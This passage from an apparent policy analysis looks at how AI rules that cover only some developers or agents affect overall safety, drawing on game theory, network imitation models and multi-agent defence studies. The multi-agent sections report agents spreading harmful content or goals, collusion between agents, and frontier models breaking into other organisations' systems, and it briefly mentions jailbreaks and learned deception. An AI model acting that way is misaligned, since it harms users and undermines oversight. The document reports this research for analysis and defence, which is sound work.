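A strict rule for the specialist alone makes the product safe, but the specialist earns nothing, because the maker contributes just enough to keep the specialist from leaving and takes all the profit. Real specialists would probably not stay in business for long on those terms. A rule for the maker alone can't backfire this way, because the specialist moves last and still gains by adding its usual 0.25.

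### Why a standard for both can help both

Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue from it, so both invest too little. If each contributed 0.50, each would earn 0.25 instead of 0.1875, and the product would be twice as safe.

The maker and the specialist can't reach that outcome just by promising to invest more. Suppose the maker keeps its promise and invests 0.50. The specialist then earns 0.25 if it also contributes 0.50, but 0.3125 if it contributes only its usual 0.25, which would leave the maker with 0.125. The maker expects this, so it doesn't invest the 0.50.

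Floors of 0.50 for the maker's model and 1 for the finished product act as a *commitment device*, which makes a promise credible by removing the option of breaking it. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the safety-only game, some pair of slightly higher floors leaves both firms better off however they divide the revenue, as long as each gets some. They suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. Another possible explanation, which the game doesn't cover, is that the rule would hurt their competitors more.

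If the firms share the work equally, a final floor between 0.50 and 1.50 leaves both better off than no rule. With a floor above 2, neither would make the product. The public might still want a floor above 1.50, because the payoffs include only the safety that customers pay for and leave out harm to others, such as strangers who suffer a cyberattack.

Covering both firms isn't enough if the maker's floor is too low. With floors of 0.05 for the maker and 0.40 for the product, the maker cuts its investment to 0.05 and final safety is still only 0.40. But if the maker's floor is 0.12, it gains too little from cutting back, so it invests the 0.25 it would have chosen without any rules. In this example, a floor of less than half that amount is enough to prevent the damage.

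### When customers also want performance

In their June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues focus on a game in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. They prove that some weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever costs rise quadratically, as above, and each firm would invest in both safety and performance without a rule.

Whether the firms would invest in safety depends on how much safety work interferes with performance. Suppose investing p in performance and s in safety costs p² + s² + 2x·p·s, so that when x is positive, doing both costs more than the sum of doing each alone. If customers value safety and performance equally, the proof covers any x below 1. If they value performance four times as much, it covers only x below 0.25. Above the limit, the firms may invest only in performance. The maker then has no safety work to withdraw, so the rule can't backfire.

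This limits what the game implies about catastrophic risk. Hospitals will pay for software that makes fewer mistakes, but few customers would pay extra for a model that refuses to help other people build a biological weapon. If makers add such safeguards for other reasons, such as their own policies or fear of regulation, the game doesn't predict how a rule for specialists would affect that work.

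### More makers and more specialists

The main results assume one maker and one specialist, and Laufer and colleagues leave competition as an open question. Competition between makers would probably reduce the backfiring. In the constructed case, the specialist earns 0.04 with a maker that invests nothing, but would earn 0.1875 with one that invests 0.25. A rival maker could therefore offer the safer model for an extra fee of 0.05. The rival would earn 0.2375 and the specialist 0.1375, so both would do better than when the maker invests nothing.

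A single maker could offer the same deal, which suggests that the result depends partly on the type of contract. Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over their shares of the revenue and still find backfiring in simulations. But changing the shares differs from paying separately for a safer model. A contract could also require a minimum level of safety from each firm, which would have much the same effect as the regulator's floors.

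Most makers have many customers, and a rule usually covers only some of them. Suppose a maker supplies ten identical specialists and its safety work costs ten times as much, so that without a rule every product again reaches 0.50. If a floor of 0.40 covers only one specialist, the maker changes nothing, because a less safe model would reduce its revenue from the other nine. It cuts back on safety work only if the floor covers at least nine of the ten.

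A floor just below the existing level is worse. If one specialist faces a floor of 0.49, the maker reduces its investment from 0.25 to 0.225. The safety of the covered product drops to 0.49, and that of the other nine drops to 0.475. A rule for medical software could therefore make unregulated tutoring software slightly less safe.

### Hidden safety and uncertain penalties

The specialist in the game knows how safe the maker's model is. In practice, as Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East, a company that builds an application can't easily identify vulnerabilities inherited from the base model. Suppose the maker has stopped investing in safety, but the specialist believes it still contributes 0.25. The specialist adds another 0.25 and sells the product, believing its safety is 0.50, above the floor of 0.40, when it is actually 0.25. This outcome is worse than the one where the specialist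 can see what the maker has done.

If customers can't judge safety either, the maker has little commercial reason to invest in it, even without a rule. The rule then displaces less safety work, but only because the maker was doing less to begin with. Requiring makers to share their test results with specialists may help more than a stricter minimum standard, since specialists can't reliably meet a standard they can't measure.

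The specialist also can't break the floor in the game, but real companies may risk doing so. When the maker invests nothing, the specialist earns 0.04 if it meets the floor of 0.40 and 0.0625 if it ignores the floor and adds only 0.25. With a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed 0.225 to make compliance worthwhile, which is more than the specialist's profit without a rule.

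A maker that expects the specialist to ignore the floor will keep investing, because it can't rely on anyone else to make up the missing safety. Poor enforcement then makes the rule useless but not harmful. The worst case is when the maker wrongly expects compliance and stops investing. The specialist adds only 0.25, and the product is half as safe as it would have been without the rule.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the specialist can replace whatever the maker leaves out. In Laufer's own example of clinical software, the maker handles training, general evaluation and built-in safeguards, while the software company handles clinical validation, human review and error monitoring. Doctors who check summaries can catch a wrong dose, but they can't easily remove a tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training. If a floor required something that only the maker could supply,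 and the maker left it out, the specialist would have to leave the market and the maker would lose its revenue too, which gives the maker a reason not to cut back. Adapting a model can also damage its safeguards, a problem that Laufer and colleagues mention but leave out of the game.

### California's rule for companion chatbots

Rules for specialists partly date from a time when companies typically built AI for a single task. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that policymakers need to check which of the past decade's policies still suit general-purpose AI, and to use constraints across the wider ecosystem.

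California's SB 243 mainly binds the company closest to the user. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a self-harm protocol and give minors break reminders. SB 53 binds model makers, but only for catastrophic risks, so it doesn't stop them from doing less about self-harm.

The break reminders can't backfire by leading the maker to cut its own safety work, because they are a feature of the app and the maker does no equivalent work. The self-harm protocol could, because a maker that expects every operator to add a filter might spend less on teaching its model to respond well to a suicidal user. The product would then become less safe if the operator's filter missed cases that the better-trained model would have handled.

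This effect is probably small. Companion apps are probably a minor part of the largest makers' business, and California is only part of the market for those apps. Makers such as OpenAI and Google also run their own chatbots, and the wrongful-death claims against them give them a strong reason to keep working on self-harm. The game much better describes a smaller maker that sells mainly to companion apps and has no chatbot of its own.

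The effect could grow as more such rules accumulate. State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Not all of these bind specialists. But if separate laws eventually covered most of a maker's customers, its position would be closer to that of the maker with nine or ten of its ten specialists regulated.

Laufer and colleagues' argument that makers would invest less is theoretical, and Laufer says the game doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. Makers rarely publish what they spend on a particular safeguard, so the best evidence would probably come from testing their models directly. Researchers could send the same self-harm prompts, without any operator's filter, to a maker's models from before and after SB 243. They could then compare the change in responses with the change in an area the law doesn't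 cover, such as medical advice. Slower progress on self-harm would be a warning sign, and a more convincing one if it appeared mainly at makers that depend on companion apps, since a general change in training methods would affect other makers too.

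## Whether safety practices spread from a few developers or agents

A rule for a few developers does more good if other developers copy what it requires. The formula represents this copying as spillover, g. In the example of three developers out of ten, spillover added only two percentage points to the reduction in harm. It would matter far more if one careful developer could change the behaviour of hundreds, or if a few protected agents could keep a whole group safe.

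### A race between safe and unsafe developers

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, built a computer model in which safe practice can spread by imitation. Each developer either always takes precautions or never does. Linked developers race each other in pairs. Each race takes W rounds of work at the safe pace, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize B. In every round, the two also share a smaller benefit b from their existing products.

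Precautions cost c per round, and a developer that skips them works s times as fast. But with probability p_f its customers find out and it gets no benefit from that round, and with probability p_r a disaster wipes out everything it has earned. The average earnings per round are

safe against safe: B/(2W) + b/2 − c

safe against unsafe: (1−p_f)·b/(s+1) + p_f·b − c

unsafe against safe: (1−p_r)·[s·B/W + (1−p_f)·s·b/(s+1)]

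unsafe against unsafe: (1−p_r)·[s·B/(2W) + (1−p_f²)·b/2]

The table gives these values for four cases that Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated. The prize is 10,000, the benefit is 4, precautions cost 1, and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. A short race takes 100 rounds and a long one takes a million.

| Earnings per round | Short race, 50% risk of disaster | Short race, 10% risk | Long race, 30% risk | Long race, 10% risk |
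|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 51 | 51 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safe against unsafe | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Unsafe against safe | 76 | 136 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 38 | 69 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

In the short race with a 50 per cent risk, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, yet each could earn more by skipping precautions, whatever the other does. Outside help is most useful in this case. At a 10 per cent risk, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so unsafe development is the desirable outcome in the model.

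In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, and precautions are worth taking because customers punish developers who skip them. At a 10 per cent risk, developers are then more careful than is desirable in the model.

"Desirable" here refers only to what the developers earn. In the model, a disaster costs the unsafe developer its earnings but harms nobody else. Some innovation that is desirable by this measure might not seem worth the risk to the people who live with it.

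Safety spreads or disappears through imitation. A randomly chosen developer A compares its total earnings, f_A, with those of a random neighbour B, and copies B's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(f_A − f_B))

If the neighbour earns 5 more, the probability is already above 99 per cent.

### Why uneven networks help

Cimpeanu and colleagues first tried networks in which every developer had the same number of links. In one, they linked each of 100 developers to all the others. In the other, they placed 1,024 developers on a grid with four neighbours each. The results were almost the same, with unsafe development taking over in most of the short races where safety would have been better for everyone.

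They then simulated 1,000 developers with about four links each on average, including a few *hubs* that had many more. This uneven network made unsafe development much less common in short races but didn't eliminate it, and it hardly helped at the lower end of the dangerous range. The improvement was greatest when a developer's neighbours were also linked to each other.

The numbers in the first column can illustrate how hubs do this. Suppose a safe hub and an unsafe hub each have 40 links, and half of each hub's neighbours are safe. The safe hub earns about 1,060 and the unsafe one about 2,280. A neighbour with four links can't earn more than about 300, so each hub's neighbours copy it. The safe hub, now surrounded by safe developers, earns 2,040. The unsafe hub no longer has safe neighbours to beat, so its earnings fall to 1,530. Each hub compares itself with one of its 40 neighbours at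 random, so the two hubs are rarely compared with each other. By the time they are, the safe one will probably be ahead, and the unsafe one will copy it.

### Fixing the best-connected developers as safe

Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, choosing those with the most links first. A regulator might do something similar by imposing strict rules on only the most influential companies.

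In the short race with a 50 per cent risk, unsafe development fell sharply as the hubs became safe. It fell less as moderately connected developers followed, and soon levelled off. When the researchers made the same best-connected tenth of developers safe in the opposite order, starting with the least connected of them, unsafe development did not fall as sharply at the start. Most of the reduction therefore came from the few developers with the most links.

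In long races, making only the largest hub (one developer in a thousand) permanently safe was usually enough to move the whole population to safety. Without such a hub, well-connected developers tended to skip precautions.

The same thing happened in the long race with a 10 per cent risk, where unsafe development is preferable in the model. According to the table, everyone then earned about 13 per cent less than if nobody took precautions. Safe hubs caused much smaller losses in the short race with a 10 per cent risk, because many other developers continued at full speed. A regulator who doesn't know how long the race will last or how dangerous it is can't tell whether making a hub safe will prevent disasters or mostly slow useful work.

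Paying hubs more did little to make up for choosing too few of them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made a randomly chosen tenth of the hubs safe and paid them so much that their neighbours would always want to copy them, safety improved only slightly.

### Whether real laboratories form such a network

The result depends heavily on summing each developer's earnings across its links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided those earnings by the number of links, the uneven network lost most of its benefit. In the example, the safe hub with 20 safe and 20 unsafe neighbours earns about 26 per link, while its unsafe neighbours earn at least 38. They therefore have no reason to copy the hub, and it has a reason to copy them.

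Adding up makes sense for a company that competes in separate markets, as Google does in search, phones and cloud computing, because each market brings in its own revenue. Dividing is probably more accurate for developers who compete for the same customers, since five rival chatbots don't create five times as much demand for chatbots.

Another problem is that the frontier has only five to ten American companies, and most of them compete directly with all the others. A network in which everyone is linked to everyone has no hubs. Suppose ten developers compete in the short race with a 50 per cent risk. If five are safe, each safe developer earns 213 and each unsafe one earns 531. If nine are safe, they earn 410 each and the unsafe one earns 680. In both cases, developers that copy the most successful one become unsafe, so making one of the ten permanently safe doesn't lead the others to become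 safe. In the simulated, fully connected population of 100, making a tenth of the developers permanently safe had very little effect on the rest.

The wider industry is more uneven. Cimpeanu and colleagues point to research showing that a few firms have many alliances and a few scientists have many co-authors. Hundreds of small AI companies may also follow what a few large ones do. But in the model, two linked developers both race and imitate each other, whereas a start-up that pays to use OpenAI's models usually isn't racing OpenAI. Small companies also contribute little to harms that need the most capable models, so their imitation matters mainly for everyday harms.

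Two of the model's creators have since co-written *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), which argues that existing models concentrate on races with one winner, although several AI systems may coexist and specialise. It also calls for models to include users, whose trust affects which products succeed. The race model represents users only through a fixed chance that customers find out about skipped precautions. If a public scandal raised that chance, precautions could become profitable even without a hub to copy.

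### Vaccinating the hubs

Hubs also matter in epidemics, but there a vaccinated person protects others by not passing on the disease, even if nobody copies him. *Epidemics on social networks* (2013), a review of the theory, describes this herd protection as a reduction in R0, the number of people each case infects at the start of an outbreak. It reports that vaccinating a few well-chosen people can make a whole network far more resistant.

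Suppose 990 people have four contacts each, ten people have 100 each, and a disease has a 10 per cent chance of passing along any contact. Well-connected people are more likely to catch the disease and to pass it on. If the contacts are otherwise random, someone who has just caught it has about 22 further contacts on average, so each case leads to about 2.2 more and the outbreak grows. Vaccinating the ten well-connected people leaves a newly infected person with about 2.4 unvaccinated contacts, so each case leads to 0.24 more. To stop the outbreak by vaccinating people at random, a health service would have to reach 55 per cent of the population instead of 1 per cent.

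This reasoning applies more easily to AI agents than to AI companies. Harmful instructions or false information can pass from one agent to the next, much as a disease does, and a protected agent can refuse to pass them on. A careful company doesn't block the spread of carelessness in the same way, because its rivals can learn careless practices without its involvement.

### Groups in which only a few agents are protected

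*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested partial protection in simulated groups of 128 agents that talked in random pairs and shared pictures. One agent started with a picture that made agents give harmful answers and tended to spread between them. The researchers protected only four agents, because protecting every agent would take a lot of resources and would be impossible if some belonged to other people.

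The four protected agents check their own conversations for harmful answers. When one finds something suspicious, it creates a harmless replacement picture that other agents choose over the harmful one. Those agents then pass the replacement on, which spreads the protection from agent to agent.

For a group without the defence, the share of infected agents, r, changes over time according to

dr/dt = β·r·(1−r)/2 − γ·r

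Here β is the chance that an infected agent passes the harmful picture to its partner, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, or 75 per cent. If β is less than twice γ, the infection dies out. The replacement used in the defence lowers β and raises γ.

The table gives the range of results across four versions of the attack and two ways of making the replacement.

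| Share of the 128 agents | No agents protected | Four agents protected |
|---|---|---|
| Infected at the peak | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Infected in round 32 | 81–91% | 51–64% |
| Infected in round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
| Infected at least once by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

By round 50, protecting 3 per cent of the agents had almost eliminated the infection, but most agents had already been infected at some point. This is an excellent result if the harm is a wrong answer that somebody can correct later. Curing an agent 20 rounds later is much less useful if it can send a customer's bank details to a stranger while infected.

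Protecting more agents helped earlier in the outbreak. As the number of protected agents rose to 16, or 12.5 per cent of the group, the peak fell to about 40 per cent. Because every agent met random partners, the group had no permanent hubs, and Wu and colleagues couldn't improve the result by protecting better-connected agents.

The defence also worked without a very reliable detector. In a separate test, a single check classified about 85 per cent of answers correctly, but a protected agent usually saw the harmful picture several times and so had more than one chance to detect it. However, all the agents used the same small model, and the researchers tested only one kind of environment. Agents from different companies might not accept or pass on the replacement as readily.

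### Whether to protect the best-connected agents

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how much hubs matter, though the researchers didn't test protection. They simulated 10,000 agents that tried to agree on one of two words, using patterns of choice taken from four language models. All the agents started with the same word. The researchers then replaced some of them with agents that always used the other word, and measured how many replacements it took to change the whole group's choice at least half the time.

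On the most uneven network, the median share of agents that had to be stubborn was 3 per cent if they were at the hubs, 16 per cent if they were placed at random and 35 per cent if they were at the least connected points. On a more even network, the three figures were 6, 13 and 15 per cent. The number needed varied a lot between models and pairs of words, from a handful of agents to nearly the whole population.

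These results suggest that agents at the hubs could easily spread a safe convention, and that an attacker who controlled the hubs could overturn one just as easily. If an operator can protect only a few agents, the hubs are therefore a sensible place to start. But neither word in the experiment was harder to use than the other, while a safe practice often takes extra time or money. Agents that would switch words to agree with their neighbours might not accept an extra security check as readily.

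*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of agents that read each other's files, suggests that protecting well-connected agents may sometimes only delay the spread of a harmful goal. Among agents active for at least five turns, 93 per cent of the well-connected ones eventually took on the goal, compared with 92 per cent of the poorly connected ones. An agent's position in the network mainly affected when it first encountered the harmful material. Once exposed, agents took on the goal at similar rates regardless of position.

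How useful the extra time is depends on how the group's agents are connected. In a star-shaped group, where every message passes through one central agent, protecting that agent stops mistakes from spreading among the others. In a group with many cross-links, harmful material blocked at a protected hub may still arrive later by another path.

### Protection that watches every agent

Some defences intervene at only a few agents but have to monitor the whole group to find them. *BlindGuard* (2025) describes one such defence, a detector that cuts the outgoing links of agents that seem compromised. In star-shaped groups, cutting off the central agent immediately protected most of the others. This worked even in a case where the detector had wrongly flagged the central agent, because the harmful message had to pass through it. In random networks, false answers could still spread along several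 paths after the detector made an early mistake.

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that dealing with the original attackers isn't enough, because agents that have accepted a false claim continue to repeat it after its source has gone. In tests, attacks succeeded more often when the defence dealt only with the original attackers than when it also corrected the agents they had misled. The difference was 11 per cent for one type of attack and 30 per cent for another. The full defence reduced the success rate of the second type from 67.5 to 2.1 per cent on one model, after three rounds of discussion.

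Protecting every agent separately can also fall short. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents that are safe on their own can secretly work together or set off failures in one another.

These experiments can't show whether guarding the whole group is better than protecting 3 per cent of it, because they used different attacks, models and measures of success. A fair comparison would use the same group and the same attack, and vary only the number of protected agents. The experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest, but it protected at most 16 of 128 agents.

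### The spread of published safety frameworks

Among real developers, the published safety framework is the clearest candidate for a practice that spread. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted a framework that September. That company was Anthropic, which called its framework the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. METR's first comparison of these frameworks, in August 2024, covered three companies, and its March 2025 edition covered twelve.

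The twelve companies' policies are similar. Eleven include measures to protect model weights, and nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Fewer companies made the more demanding commitments, with eight giving conditions for halting deployment and seven for halting development. None of the twelve is Chinese, and Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, is also absent.

Much of the growth from one policy to twelve seems to reflect common pressure more than companies gradually copying a successful rival. In May 2024, between the first policy and METR's twelfth, sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. There was a burst of publication around that deadline, with Cohere's and xAI's documents dating from the same month. The total then stopped growing, and METR still counted twelve in December 2025.

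Similar wording doesn't prove that rivals copied the early adopters either, since the companies could have taken the same ideas from METR. The early policies from Anthropic and others may still have influenced rivals indirectly, through governments, which could hardly have asked sixteen companies for frameworks so soon if nobody had written one.

Since January 2026, California law has also required large frontier developers to have a safety framework, so a framework that a company adopts now, or keeps when it would prefer to drop it, is weak evidence of imitation. Voluntary adoption may have made the law easier to pass, but an evaluator who credits early adopters with all later frameworks would be attributing the law's effect to them.

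Suppose six of the nine companies that METR added in March 2025 would have published frameworks anyway because of the Seoul promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would deserve credit for only the other three. If these three newly added companies caused a tenth of the harm outside the original group, and their frameworks removed a twentieth of that, spillover would reduce harm outside the group by 0.5 per cent. These numbers are invented and could easily be wrong, but the effect will usually be much smaller when measured by reduction in harm than by number of documents. xAI had published a draft framework by February 2025 and still got a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute in 2026.

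Copying can also lower standards. Companies that watch their competitors could adopt better practices from them, but they could also invoke clauses that let them relax safeguards to match their rivals.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

One company followed another more directly in September 2026. On the 12th, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, coordinate the pace of development and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

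OpenAI's pledge is better evidence of imitation than the frameworks are, because Altman referred to a specific commitment that a rival had just made. The pledge is also hard to explain with the race model, in which a developer copies a neighbour that earns more. OpenAI made its promise before anybody could know whether outside evaluators would help or hurt Anthropic's business. A company may follow a rival because it would look bad not to, or because the rival's commitment makes its own less of a burden.

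The second reason resembles a strategy that Cimpeanu and colleagues left out, in which a developer is careful only if its rivals are. They expect that adding it would make little difference in a short race but could matter in a long one, at least where all developers have similar numbers of links. If OpenAI's pledge follows this strategy, OpenAI could drop it after Anthropic dropped its own commitment.

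Pressure on both companies could also explain part of this. Both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, and both companies had paused some work. OpenAI might have invited outside evaluators even if Anthropic hadn't done so first, though perhaps later or on weaker terms.

The response from other companies was weaker. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", which doesn't commit xAI to anything, and Zuckerberg implied a few days later that the industry had no need to slow down. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which includes an external auditor. If Google or Meta lets outsiders examine its models in 2027, it may be following the accord rather than Anthropic. The 17 days between Amodei's essay and the accord are the only period in which imitation can be identified reasonably clearly, and OpenAI made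 the only matching pledge reported from that time.

A pledge also doesn't reduce harm by itself. An auditor who checks each year whether a company followed its own rules has a different job from an evaluator who works alongside its staff and sees a model before release. For the pledge to count as spillover, OpenAI's evaluators would need enough access to find a problem that its own staff missed or ignored, and OpenAI would have to fix it.

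## How the effect of a partial measure is estimated

Estimating the effect of a partial measure requires estimates of the formula's four inputs: risk share, efficacy, displacement and spillover. No single method provides all four, so evaluators have to combine methods. They can ask experts, simulate the measure, or compare developers and periods with and without it.

### Asking experts

In a *Delphi study*, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds from September to November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters.

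For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, once for each of two scenarios. The top level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices and take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks.

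| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None fell below 5 per cent.

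For the risks in the table, the chance of catastrophe falls by roughly 40 to 60 per cent. An evaluator can't use this reduction as the efficacy of any particular measure, because the second scenario doesn't specify what the measures are or whom they cover. One expert may have pictured strict rules for three companies, and another a mild code for everybody. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short because they worried that specific figures would anchor the answers, and they accept that this made the comparison noisier. They also didn't ask which mitigations would work.

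The absolute probabilities may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

The study is clearer about who should act. For nearly all 24 risks, the experts held general-purpose AI developers highly or primarily responsible, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable but at most moderately responsible. The responsibility ratings support aiming measures at developers instead of users, but they don't help to choose between covering three developers and covering ten, because the study treated all general-purpose developers as one group. They also can't be used as shares of risk, because they combine how much harm an actor causes with how much it could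 and should do about it.

An earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), did ask 76 experts about 27 particular measures. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information was rated highest, with 70 to 91 per cent of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreeing that it would effectively reduce the risk. These percentages don't show how large a reduction the experts expected. Even 91 per cent could agree on a measure that each of them expects to remove only a twentieth of the harm. The survey also assumed that the law would require every measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it, which are the conditions most in doubt with a partial measure.

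Experts can give more useful answers if they forecast a specific event with and without a specific measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports such forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In the same scenario, the forecast fell to 0.4 per cent if frontier models were required to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

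The package therefore removes about two-thirds of the total risk and nearly 90 per cent of the increase due to AI. It is unclear how much of this reduction comes from the rules for AI developers, since DNA screening would help even if AI models had no safeguards. To estimate the effect of partial coverage, the institute would have to ask the experts again with the AI rules binding only three named developers. The difference between the two answers would reflect the experts' combined beliefs about risk share, displacement and spillover.

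Forecasts like these need checking against events. Most participants didn't expect a model to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Specialists also don't always forecast better than others. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions made before the results came out of a randomised trial on whether language models help people with laboratory work. Superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their past accuracy, did better than the biosecurity and virology experts.

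### Simulating a regulator with too little time

A simulation shows what follows from a set of assumptions, including some that nobody can yet check. The network model of safe and unsafe developers is one example. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates a regulator that receives reports of AI risks but has time for only about half of the work they involve. The regulator can concentrate on the most serious reports or take them all in turn, which is much like choosing between targeted and broad measures.

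In an average month, ordinary users send 25 reports, organised public testing produces 12, and experts send five. The potential damage of each report comes from a Pareto distribution, the heavy-tailed curve used earlier for risk shares. Experts' reports have the heaviest tail, with an α of 1.5, and users' reports the thinnest, with an α of 3. A report's priority is

log(1 + accessibility × potential damage)

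where accessibility, between 0 and 1, is how easily people could run into the problem or exploit it. The logarithm keeps a few enormous risks from dominating the ranking.

Cebrian and colleagues ran each of four policies 100 times over 15 simulated months. The last column of the table can be derived from the two before it.

| Policy | Potential damage per report handled | Cost per report | Damage per unit of cost |
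|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random order | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| High priority, but spread over types of risk | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Putting the highest priorities first tripled the potential damage addressed per report. Because serious reports take longer to handle, the regulator addressed about 2.4 times as much potential damage for the same amount of work. Spreading attention over different types of risk reduced the damage the regulator could address by only about 5 per cent, which seems a small loss for not ignoring whole categories.

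The priority policy mostly neglected reports from ordinary users. In a further version of the model, people report less when the regulator ignores them and more when it acts, so experts sent more reports and users sent fewer. Security and alignment problems became rarer, while problems with content moderation and everyday use came back. Because fewer people were reporting those everyday problems, a regulator that relied on the reports it received could easily conclude that the problems had gone away.

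The size of the gain depends on numbers that the researchers chose. With their settings, experts send 12 per cent of the reports, but those reports account for roughly half of the potential damage. If users' reports were just as serious, choosing well among reports would still help, but there would be less reason to favour experts. The simulation assumes that AI risk is concentrated, so it can't be evidence that it is. It also assumes that handling a report leads to a fix.

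The researchers repeated the exercise with 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content. They calculated each conversation's potential damage from an automatic toxicity score. This shows that the method can rank real conversations, but not that the highest-ranked ones would have hurt anybody.

### Comparing before and after, covered and uncovered

The simplest method is to compare counts from before and after a measure. In June 2023 OpenAI updated ChatGPT in a way that made jailbreaking harder. Using a collection of more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts from online communities, Cebrian and colleagues extended the rising trend from before the update and compared it with the smaller number of prompts that appeared afterwards. They treated the gap as the effect of the update. But nobody knows whether the trend would have continued without the update. Some users may have lost interest,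 or moved to private groups or other models.

Rapid growth in the use of AI also makes such comparisons difficult. The OECD's monitor recorded about 20 AI incidents a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023. If incidents would otherwise have doubled in a year and a rule prevented a third of them, the count would still rise by a third, and the rule would appear ineffective.

Economists usually deal with a trend like this by comparing the change in a covered group with the change in an uncovered one, a method called *difference in differences*. It assumes that the measure doesn't affect the uncovered group, which is a bad assumption for a partial AI measure.

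Suppose three covered developers have 100 incidents a month between them, and seven uncovered developers also have 100. A rule prevents 30 incidents at the covered developers, but ten of these reappear at the others. Incidents fall to 70 in the covered group and rise to 110 in the uncovered group, so the true reduction is 20. Comparing the two groups gives a reduction of 40, because the method treats the rise of ten as an increase that the covered developers would also have had without the rule. If the uncovered developers instead copy the rule and prevent ten of their own incidents, the true reduction is 40 and the comparison gives 20. The comparison therefore overstates the effect of a partial measure when incidents are displaced to uncovered developers, and understates it when the benefits spill over to them.

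A better method is to combine the covered and uncovered groups and compare their total with something the rule can't affect, such as a kind of harm it doesn't address. Researchers in Jersey City did something similar when they watched the blocks around the policed areas separately instead of using them as the comparison.

There are also too few developers for a reliable estimate, since one unusual company among the five to ten at the American frontier can determine the result. Bogotá could choose at random among 1,919 streets, but a law with a revenue threshold covers the largest developers, which differ from the rest in many other ways. Where a rule has a sharp threshold, researchers often compare those just above it with those just below, but very few AI developers are likely to have both a large enough model and revenue close to $500 million.

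Several things also tend to change at once. California's law, Anthropic's new safety policy, the government's restrictions on some models, the August pauses and the White House accord all came within a nine-month period in 2026. If the number of incidents at the leading developers fell that autumn, any of these could be the reason. Comparing states doesn't help much, because a developer normally offers the same model in California and Texas.

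### Catastrophes that haven't happened

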